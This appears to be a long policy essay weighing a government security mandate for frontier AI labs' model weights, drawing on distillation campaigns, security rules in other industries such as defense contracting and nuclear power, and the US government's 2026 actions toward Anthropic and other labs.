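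The published numbers are not enough to establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small set of excellent worked answers late in training can improve a model a great deal, so volume is a bad measure of how much distillation matters. To judge that, outsiders would need to see the same model trained with and without the distilled data, and only the Chinese companies could run that comparison.

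The line between theft and normal practice is also unclear. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) pointed out that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series, and that academics often distill companies' models for research. The agencies object to the fraud, the scale and the breach of the labs' terms of use. A security rule aimed at distillation would have to distinguish customers who distill models for legitimate research from those running fraudulent copying campaigns.

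### What distillation does to the case for a mandate

A distiller needs only a model's answers, which a lab provides to every customer who buys access. A lab could therefore keep its weights at SL5 and lose as much to distillers as a lab at SL1. Supporters of a mandate who cite the September advisory as a reason to lock down weights are citing evidence of distillation, which securing weights would not prevent.

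The copying campaigns may weaken the case for protecting weights. If Chinese companies can get much of a model's ability by buying subscriptions, they gain less from stealing the weights. This applies mainly to models on sale, because nobody can distill a model that the lab keeps entirely to itself. Internal models are also the ones that might speed up a rival's research the most, so a mandate focused on them would lose little of its justification.

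Distillation could justify a different mandate, requiring labs to verify customers and watch for coordinated accounts. A lab that does this alone turns away paying customers, and the distillers can move to a competitor. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among American labs. The government has so far preferred partnership. In its April memo, the White House offered to share information about the campaigns and help companies coordinate, a response that Lawfare found underwhelming. Other proposals would punish the distillers, which would not require labs to change anything. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Just Security favors a phased escalation under existing laws.

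Blocking distillation could make stealing weights more attractive. Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called such methods "inherently escalatory" and expected that, if taken far enough, they would involve substantial support from China's security services. A company that can buy what it needs has little reason to ask a spy agency for help. If labs stopped distillation while their weights were still at SL3, they might shift the risk to weight theft rather than reduce it.

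### The Binance comparison

A theft outside the AI industry better shows what a determined state can do to a rich company. In late October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In November Futurism reported that Binance's investigators had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only novel part of the attack.

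Binance had money and strong commercial reasons to protect itself. Supporters of laissez-faire expect labs to defend themselves for the same two reasons, so the theft counts against their position, though it does not show that a government rule would have kept the hackers out. The sham interviews also seem a useful warning for labs, which recruit constantly and whose engineers get many unexpected job offers.

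The secret keys that control a cryptocurrency account are short enough to write on a card, while a model's weights fill terabytes, and a lab can limit how fast they leave its network. A hacker who gets as far into a lab as into a cryptocurrency exchange may therefore still fail to steal the weights. But a theft of weights may be harder to notice. Binance could hardly have missed its loss, because the money was gone, whereas a lab whose weights are copied still has the original and its systems keep working.

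### Two readings of a thin record

The absence of a confirmed weight theft has two common explanations. One is that the threat is overstated, because states have not tried very hard or because labs' defenses have been good enough. The other is that good spies are not caught, and firms that do catch one have reasons to stay silent. Disclosure can scare off customers and investors, and it reveals to the intruder what the lab knows.

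The labs' behavior fits the second explanation fairly well. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion, but both it and Anthropic publicized the distillation campaigns. A break-in makes a lab look careless, while distillation makes it look cheated, and complaining about it can support demands for government help. The incidents that labs choose to disclose are therefore a poor sample of what happens to them.

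A thief would also have reason to hide the theft. Banerjee argues in a forum post that a state such as Russia would not profit from selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. It would more likely use the model privately, for hacking or research. The lack of suspicious copies on the market is therefore weak evidence that no model has been stolen.

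But some versions of the second explanation make predictions that have not held up well. Marc Andreessen assumed in 2024 that China was downloading every leading lab's research nightly. If Chinese companies had been receiving that research, they would have had little obvious reason to run thousands of fake accounts to collect answers one at a time. The campaigns suggest that the companies behind them do not have the weights of the models they query. A Chinese intelligence service might still have the weights and refuse to share them, because a sudden jump in DeepSeek's models could reveal the theft.

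An absence of reported thefts can never be evidence that a theft happened, though people sometimes argue as if it were. How much it should lower the estimated probability of a theft depends on how often thefts come to light. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The table uses invented numbers to show what probability she should assign after hearing of no theft.

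| | Labs disclose 40% of the thefts they notice | A rule makes them disclose every theft they notice |
|---|---|---|
| Labs notice 25% of thefts | 47% | 43% |
| Labs notice 80% of thefts | 40% | 17% |

In the top row, only 10% of thefts become public without the rule and 25% with it, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none happened in either case. The reporting rule makes that lack of reports informative in the bottom row, where labs are good at noticing thefts. Anthropic's proposed rule, for instance, would start its 15-day clock when the lab discovers a theft, so a lab that never discovers one would comply fully without reporting anything.

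Such rules would be more useful if labs also reported serious attempts that failed, which are more common than successes. The number of attempts that got past the outer defenses would help show how hard states are trying, and if they are trying hard, some attempts would probably share tools or methods with known foreign groups. These reports would still miss the most skillful intruders, and as the Ding case shows, identifying the person who took something may not establish which government, if any, he served.

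The more direct test is to have teams with classified knowledge of foreign hackers' methods search the labs' networks and old records for intruders that the labs missed. If the threat is overstated, repeated searches should find little beyond ordinary crime. If good spies are avoiding notice, some searches should find intrusions that began months or years earlier. The public might hear only a summary, because the details would reveal how the agencies recognize foreign spies. Under partnership, a lab could refuse the search, and the labs with the most to fear from the result would have the strongest reason to refuse. Requiring a search would cost far less than requiring SL4, and someone who doubts that states are stealing from labs could support it to find out.

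Even a clean result would mostly describe the past, because a state that had little reason to steal GPT-4 may have a strong reason to steal a successor to Mythos.

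## How security mandates have worked in other industries

If careless officials carried out a compulsory search of a lab's networks, they could miss intruders and leave behind a record of the lab's weaknesses that someone else could steal. The best evidence on whether the government could run such a search, or enforce any other rule for labs, comes from industries that already have security rules, such as nuclear power, health care and defense.

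Mitch and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these rules in their 2025 report for RAND. Between January and March of that year they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and they also studied eight sets of rules. (They write of seven, but their table lists eight.)

| What the rules protect | Who runs them | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | CISA, until 2023 | Cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update |
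| The electric grid | An industry body, with federal backing since 2005 | Standards left out some recommended practices |
| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operators need not defend against a foreign enemy |
| Classified information at contractors | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | A large backlog of background checks |
| Sensitive unclassified information at contractors | The Pentagon | Firms often skipped required measures |
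| Cloud services for federal agencies | General Services Administration | Delays led some agencies to use uncertified services |
| Health records | Department of Health and Human Services | The number of investigators fell as breaches rose |
| Payment card data | A council of card industry firms | Some approved scanners missed known flaws |

The researchers spoke to few current lab employees, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. A bigger problem is that firms publish little about how often attackers get in, so the researchers could not say which approach gives the best security. Their report is therefore better evidence on whether firms follow security rules than on whether those rules keep attackers out.

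### What a working mandate needs

Mitch and colleagues found that rules worked less well if any of four elements was weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it.

The electric grid is the closest thing on record to a trial of partnership followed by a mandate, and its history favors the mandate. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, utilities formed a body to write voluntary reliability standards, which some of them did not fully follow. After an even larger blackout in 2003, the industry body supported a law that would let it penalize violators, and Congress passed one in 2005. But utilities have a stronger reason than AI labs to want each other bound by rules, because one careless utility can black out its neighbors, while a theft from one AI lab does not shut down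 the others.

Requirements can prescribe a measure, such as a fence, or an outcome, such as keeping intruders out. The chemical program set 18 outcomes and let each site choose how to reach them, because a fence makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus. Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and to check, but they can lead firms to comply without improving their security. Outcome-based rules let firms find better methods, but inspectors have to judge whether each firm's plan is good enough, which takes more skill.

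The government could not regulate AI labs simply by borrowing an existing prescriptive rulebook. The RAND team compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance and found that several important measures had no detailed standard. These include monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and running regular drills in which testers try to steal them.

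Verification had the clearest effect on compliance. The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. It also had too few people to keep checking. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, leaving as few as 60 people at one point to oversee more than a million organizations.

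### Defense contractors

Defense contractors are a closer match for AI labs, because foreign intelligence services target both. Contractors that do classified work must follow the National Industrial Security Program's detailed procedures for handling secrets. A firm needs a government clearance to do this work and can lose it, and employees who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison.

Some of this program's worst known failures involved people who had passed its checks. Edward Snowden was working for a cleared contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took NSA files in 2013. Harold Martin, who also worked for Booz Allen, had hoarded classified material at home for years when the FBI arrested him in 2016. A lab that vetted its staff to the same standard would still need to limit how much any one of them could copy.

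The other set of rules covers sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for Congress. Since 2016, a contract clause has required those that handle such information to meet 110 security requirements. But the Pentagon accepted each company's own claim that it complied, and in 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently do so. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

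Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet the requirements, and at least one major theft followed soon after. In January and February 2018, according to American officials, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare, including plans for a new anti-ship missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network. The public does not know whether the contractor had complied, so the theft could show either that a rule is weak when nobody checks compliance or that meeting the 110 requirements was not enough to stop a state.

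The second possibility would not be surprising, because the Pentagon did not design the 110 requirements to stop the most capable attackers. It has 24 further requirements for that purpose, which it planned to apply only to the most critical information. RAND likewise places the contractor standard at SL3.

### Ten years without routine outside checks

Congress responded to the inspector general's findings by ordering a better system, and in 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. The program has three levels. Firms with only basic contract information would assess themselves against 15 requirements each year. Every three years, most firms with sensitive defense information would have to pass a private assessor's inspection covering all 110 requirements. The Pentagon's own assessors would inspect firms with the most critical information.

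After complaints about cost and complexity, officials redesigned the program, and its first phase, which relied mostly on self-assessment, began only in November 2025. Outside certification was due a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026. Most firms still assess their own compliance, ten years after the 110 requirements were introduced. Those requirements still bind contractors, and the government will inspect some contractors, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025). Officials must also remove certification requirements from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

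Part of the problem was a shortage of inspectors. About 80,000 contractors needed the middle level of certification, according to ExecutiveGov, and GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025. To inspect every contractor every three years, each firm would have had to do about 290 inspections a year, more than one every working day. Pentagon officials told GAO they could issue waivers if shortages became serious, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

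The Pentagon also had trouble vetting its cybersecurity assessors. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes a 2025 inspector general audit, which found that the Pentagon had not properly ensured that assessment firms were eligible before authorizing them. Proposals to have licensed private auditors inspect AI labs, such as the Great American AI Act draft, could face the same problem, because they would also need competent officials to vet the auditors.

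The Pentagon's own staff were barely prepared. Program officials hoped 70% of the relevant purchasing staff, or about 113,000 people by GAO's calculation, would take an introductory course within a year of the program's start. After seven months, 267 had finished it.

Officials blamed the suspension on cost. Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who wanted to "clear bureaucratic roadblocks" and said the change did not weaken the focus on cybersecurity. According to GovCon Wire's *DoW CMMC Phase II Cyber Requirements Suspension*, the head of the Small Business Administration said that more than 100,000 small businesses faced costs of up to nearly $600,000. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment alone would cost from about $4,000 to $118,000. The gap probably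 reflects the cost of meeting the security requirements, which had applied to contractors since 2016. If so, much of the complaint was about the cost of obligations that firms had already accepted.

Contractors sent the Pentagon more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses are weak evidence of whether the program improved security, since they came mostly from those paying for it. Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who had helped build the program, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Pentagon's review was still under way that autumn, and in late October Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several short- and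 medium-term changes.

During its review, the Pentagon asked industry which CMMC requirements meaningfully reduce risk, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. This may be the most revealing part of the review, because after ten years the Pentagon was still asking something a regulator should know before it makes tens of thousands of firms comply.

Many firms are not sure of their own compliance either. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, only two-thirds of contractors that had submitted scores were extremely or very confident that those scores were accurate. The median contractor thought it was 70% ready for an outside inspection. CyberSheath sells compliance help and so benefits from such findings, but they are consistent with the 2019 audit.

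### The gap around model weights

A lab that works for the Pentagon must follow the contractor rules, but these would not normally cover its most valuable property, its commercial model. The rules cover sensitive information that the government creates or that a firm handles on the government's behalf. GAO notes that the definition excludes information a firm holds in its own systems if it did not come from the government. The rules for federal cloud services have a similar gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that a lab can offer its model to agencies through an approved cloud provider without applying the full set of controls to the computers on which it develops the model.

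Congress tried to close this gap in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering dangers such as disloyal insiders, tampering and theft. The Pentagon was to build on existing programs such as CMMC where it could, and to report on its progress by June 2026. The following month the Pentagon suspended outside certification under CMMC. AI suppliers could therefore face new requirements but be the only ones checking their own compliance.

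### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Nuclear power shows that the government can inspect intensively when it has the authority and the staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the license that every plant needs. Its inspectors work at the plants full time. At least once every three years, they also oversee a mock attack on each plant, in which a trained team tries to reach vital equipment. Operators report performance measures, and the commission does more inspections of those with recurring problems.

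No attacker has caused a release of radiation from an American nuclear plant. Inspections may be part of the reason, but few people have tried, and thick concrete would protect a reactor even without inspections. Nuclear plants also change slowly. An operator can run the same reactor for 40 years or more, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has time to learn the reactor's weaknesses.

Under a federal rule from 1967, nuclear plant operators do not have to protect their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. They prepare for terrorists and saboteurs, and the government is responsible for defending against armies. Even the strictest civilian security mandate therefore does not require a company to defeat a hostile state by itself, as a binding SL5 requirement would. This is a point in favor of the partnership position, or of a mandate under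 which the government provides much of the defense.

The chemical program was lighter. Facilities with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist and write security plans, which federal inspectors reviewed. The screening identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, and CISA could no longer enforce the rules.

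A mandate can therefore lapse even with nearly unanimous support in one house of Congress. A lab that expected this might put off expensive security measures in the hope that the law would expire before it had to pay for them. The end of the program could have shown whether firms keep up their defenses when no law requires it, but CISA lost its best means of finding out when it lost the power to demand inspections.

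### The government's own breaches

Critics of mandates point out that the government has failed to protect its own secrets. They often cite three cases, each relevant to a different part of a possible rule for labs.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which ran federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. If the government vetted AI researchers, it would collect the same kind of information about them, and a foreign intelligence service that stole it could use it to choose whom to bribe or blackmail.

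In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the NSA. Others used one of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which shut down hospitals, ports and factories around the world. Officials who tested an AI lab's defenses would similarly produce a list of methods that work against that lab. They could reduce the danger of a leak by leaving the detailed results with the lab and keeping only a summary.

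The third case is the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into at least nine federal agencies and around 100 companies. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the operation after finding the hackers in its own network. The case is evidence against the idea that government is better than industry at noticing spies. It is weaker evidence that companies do better on their own, since most of the victims were private companies that also failed to notice.

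The Pentagon has also fallen short of the requirements it sets for contractors. An earlier GAO audit found that Pentagon systems for sensitive unclassified information met only 78% of them, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards*.

The government's security failures are easier to find than those of private firms because inspectors general and GAO publish audits, while the December reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic remain secret. Comparing known failures will therefore make the government look worse than it is. But a lab deciding whether to hand over its secrets still has good reason to care about the government's record, however it compares with industry's.

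### Who would do the inspecting

The agencies that would most likely help or inspect labs have been shrinking. CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and lost roughly a third of them that year. The administration's 2026 budget request would have funded about 2,650 positions, down from about 3,700. Mitch and colleagues report that cuts in early 2025 also reduced CISA's red team. In one exercise, that team spent about eight months attacking a federal agency the way a foreign state would, compared with the two or three months a private team typically spends.

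The NSA has the deepest knowledge of foreign hackers. Its size is secret, but it reportedly planned to cut as many as 2,000 civilian jobs in 2025. It gives defense contractors free threat intelligence and automated tests of their networks, but only about 1,600 companies were using its services in August 2025, according to GAO. That is less than 1% of the Pentagon's suppliers. Industry representatives told GAO that the help was generally useful, so the low number may mean that small firms had not heard of it or that the NSA could not serve many more. Either way, the program suggests that useful free help can still reach very few of the firms that need it.

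CAISI is much smaller. Its predecessor had a budget of about $10 million in 2024, and Congress provided a similar sum for 2026. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 40 people. That is eight for each of five labs, and they would also have to test models for dangerous abilities. Eight skilled inspectors could learn a lot about one lab, but they could hardly cover its software, suppliers, buildings and staff.

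Slow background checks would be another bottleneck, since the agency that clears contractors' employees already had a substantial backlog when RAND studied it. Labs compete to hire people within weeks, so they could lose recruits to the delay even if every applicant passed.

Congress can pay for more staff, but new inspectors take time to hire and train, and labs can pay them far more than the government can. Someone who expects decisive AI within two years therefore has to judge the agencies roughly as they are now.

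### Four options for AI labs

Mitch and colleagues used the lessons from other industries to sketch four ways of governing lab security, and rated each one.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government authorizes labs that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
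| An industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Labs regulate themselves, with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are predictions, and they mostly follow from how much legal force each option has. The researchers would base the choice mainly on perceived risk, but also want policymakers to consider whether market incentives are already strong enough. Two people could therefore agree on every rating and still choose options at opposite ends of the table.

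Under the strictest option, a new law would make CAISI a regulator, with the toughest duties for models trained with the most computing power. Labs would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government hackers would test the defenses of the highest-risk labs. A lab that failed to comply would first get a plan and a deadline of 30 days for critical problems or 90 for moderate ones. If it still did not comply, it could face fines, public exposure or an order to stop training or releasing models.

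The fines might be too small to make labs comply. In RAND's example, a lab that repeatedly failed to put core security controls in place would pay at most $10 million. If reaching SL4 cost $500 million a year, as in the earlier hypothetical, a lab that considered only the money would pay the fine instead. Penalties for systemic failures or willful negligence would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, but would still take 98 days to reach $500 million. The power to stop a training run would matter far more, but it would also be the easiest to misuse, so support for this option depends on trusting officials' restraint as well as their skill.

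The second option would use the government's power as a customer by requiring a lab to pass a security assessment before federal agencies could use its models. More sensitive work would require a higher security level. Models that handle Secret or Top Secret data would need SL5, while the mandatory option aims only for SL3 and SL4. But a lab could avoid the higher levels by turning down that work. RAND also judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, so strictly enforcing that level might leave the government without any frontier models for its most secret work.

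An industry body would understand the technology best and could update its rules quickly. But it would depend on labs to join and to let it publish their failures. Voluntary help, the fourth option, would put the least pressure on labs.

### What carries over to AI labs

Governments tend to impose security rules on firms that attackers especially want to rob, so regulated firms may suffer more thefts even if the rules help. This may help explain why most of the failures in this record happened under a mandate. In an invented example, hackers attack a regulated weapons supplier 100 times a year and succeed 20 times, while they attack an unregulated toy maker 10 times and succeed 5 times. They succeed against the supplier four times as often, but the supplier stops 80% of attacks and the toy maker only 50%. To judge a rule, one would need to know how the same firms would have done without it.

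The contractor program is also a poor test of a full mandate, because for most of its history nobody routinely checked whether contractors met the requirement. That history is evidence against self-assessment, and therefore against any AI law that makes labs describe their security without letting anyone inspect it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if competent inspectors visited every lab.

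The number of firms makes the biggest difference. The Pentagon's CMMC program was crippled by a shortage of assessors for its 80,000 contractors, many of them small businesses with no security staff. There are only about five frontier labs, all of which can afford experts, and a regulator could assign a permanent team to each, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with nuclear plants. That shortage is therefore weak evidence against a mandate limited to frontier labs, but stronger evidence against one that also covers their many suppliers.

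The speed of change in AI weighs against a mandate. The Pentagon's security rules for contractors still rely on a 2020 version of the federal standard. A newer version came out in May 2024, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but GAO reports that the Pentagon had not yet adopted it. Once it does, assessors would need up to a year to update their training and exams. Such a delay does limited harm when the main danger is a missing software update or a weak password, but a two-and-a-half-year-old rule for AI labs would have been written before anyone had seen a model like Mythos break into a network.

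Rules that require an outcome should stay useful longer than lists of measures. A requirement that a lab keep expert hackers away from its weights would still make sense after the technology changed, and testers could check whether the lab met it by regularly trying to break in. But the testers would have to be about as good as the spies they imitate, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has been losing the people who do that work.

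## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

Even skilled inspectors could misuse the power to declare a lab insecure and halt its work, for example by threatening a lab that criticized the president or refused a contract. The US government used national security powers on AI companies several times in 2026. The four main cases offer only indirect evidence about the risk of misuse under a security mandate, because none concerned how well a lab guarded its model weights. But they show whether officials used each power for its intended purpose, followed the required steps and corrected their mistakes.

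| Case (2026) | Legal basis | Trigger | Outcome | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, March 3 | Two procurement laws | Anthropic refused two military uses of its models | One designation struck down, the other in force | Split |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | The president's authority over agencies | Models' growing hacking abilities | Voluntary review before release | None known |
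| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Export control law | Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fully withdrawn on June 30 | None known |
| Review framework and reporting duty, August to October | The June order and agreements with labs; officials cited no statute for the duty | Deadline in the order, then incidents involving labs' own models | Framework unpublished, penalties unstated | None known |

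### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025, it told the company to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

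Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, under two laws that let officials exclude risky technology suppliers from government contracts. Lawfare reported only one known earlier public use of either law, in September 2025.

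Congress passed the law known as Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalized technology industry. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked that designation in March and struck it down on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a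 model once the military has installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. It then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

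The other designation rests on Section 4713, which can apply to contracts across the whole government. Challenges to it go to a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. That court refused to pause the designation in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, and Anthropic complained that nobody had told it promptly (Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained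 models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

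Two courts have looked at much the same conduct and disagreed about whether it was retaliation. Whichever is right, the Pentagon could have taken the milder step of letting the contract end, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Instead Hegseth announced a boycott that Section 3252 does not authorize. Justice Department lawyers later told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

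Defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when it depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker reason to call the vendor a potential saboteur, especially because the Pentagon's own security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos within weeks of the designation.

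The case also shows that a company can lose a lot of business while it waits for courts to rule. Lin acted within a month of Hegseth's announcement, but the designation under Section 4713 stayed in force for the rest of the year's litigation. Anthropic estimated its lost business at billions of dollars.

### A voluntary order that rules out licensing

On May 21, Trump canceled the signing of an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review of new models in that draft, while IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the 90-day review as already voluntary. The version he signed on June 2 has a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

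The NSA runs the classified tests under the AI executive order, and agencies set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer that offers the government early access to such a model can help officials choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government must protect what it receives from hackers and disloyal insiders. This matters because a spy who can't get into the lab might find it easier to reach an unreleased model at an agency.

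Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause that addressed fears of compulsion, under which nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause only stops officials from citing that section as authority to require a license. They keep any powers they already have under other laws.

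The law firm Skadden warned clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could lead to more substantial oversight, and Ropes & Gray, another law firm, wrote of its "mandatory implications". Ropes & Gray also pointed out that the government had chosen an intelligence agency, the NSA, to lead the evaluation of commercial products. The NSA has its own use for models that are good at hacking, so it is not a neutral judge of which ones the government should see first.

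### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest models. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular product needs a license, so he didn't have to write a general rule. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed out. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

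The US order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company presumably did this because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). But his letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On June 18 the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter to the Commerce Department that described the action as a significant new application of export controls and raised questions about what it meant for the rest of the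 industry.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. In July the head of the department's export bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

This case fits its legal purpose better than the Pentagon's designation does, because export controls are meant to keep tools such as powerful hacking software from foreign spies. Officials also reversed themselves in 18 days. The method was still crude, since the ban treated a British nurse the same as a Chinese intelligence officer, and a spy who planned to steal the weights would not have applied for a license.

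Anthropic also made a concession in return for the reversal. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Anthropic had little room to bargain while its best products were offline. The government gained some say over future releases, roughly what a licensing law would have given it, without a vote in Congress or a judge's ruling.

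Officials could also get results without a letter. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. When a company dares not refuse an informal request, it usually has no formal order to challenge in court.

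### The unpublished framework

On August 4 the White House presented its finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies agreed to it. Officials did not let them photograph or scan the document, and participants have since relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

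The public therefore knows the terms only from the June order and from people who were present. The framework covers closed models but not, for now, open-weight ones. It had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It defined covered models so vaguely that one person summarized the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean".

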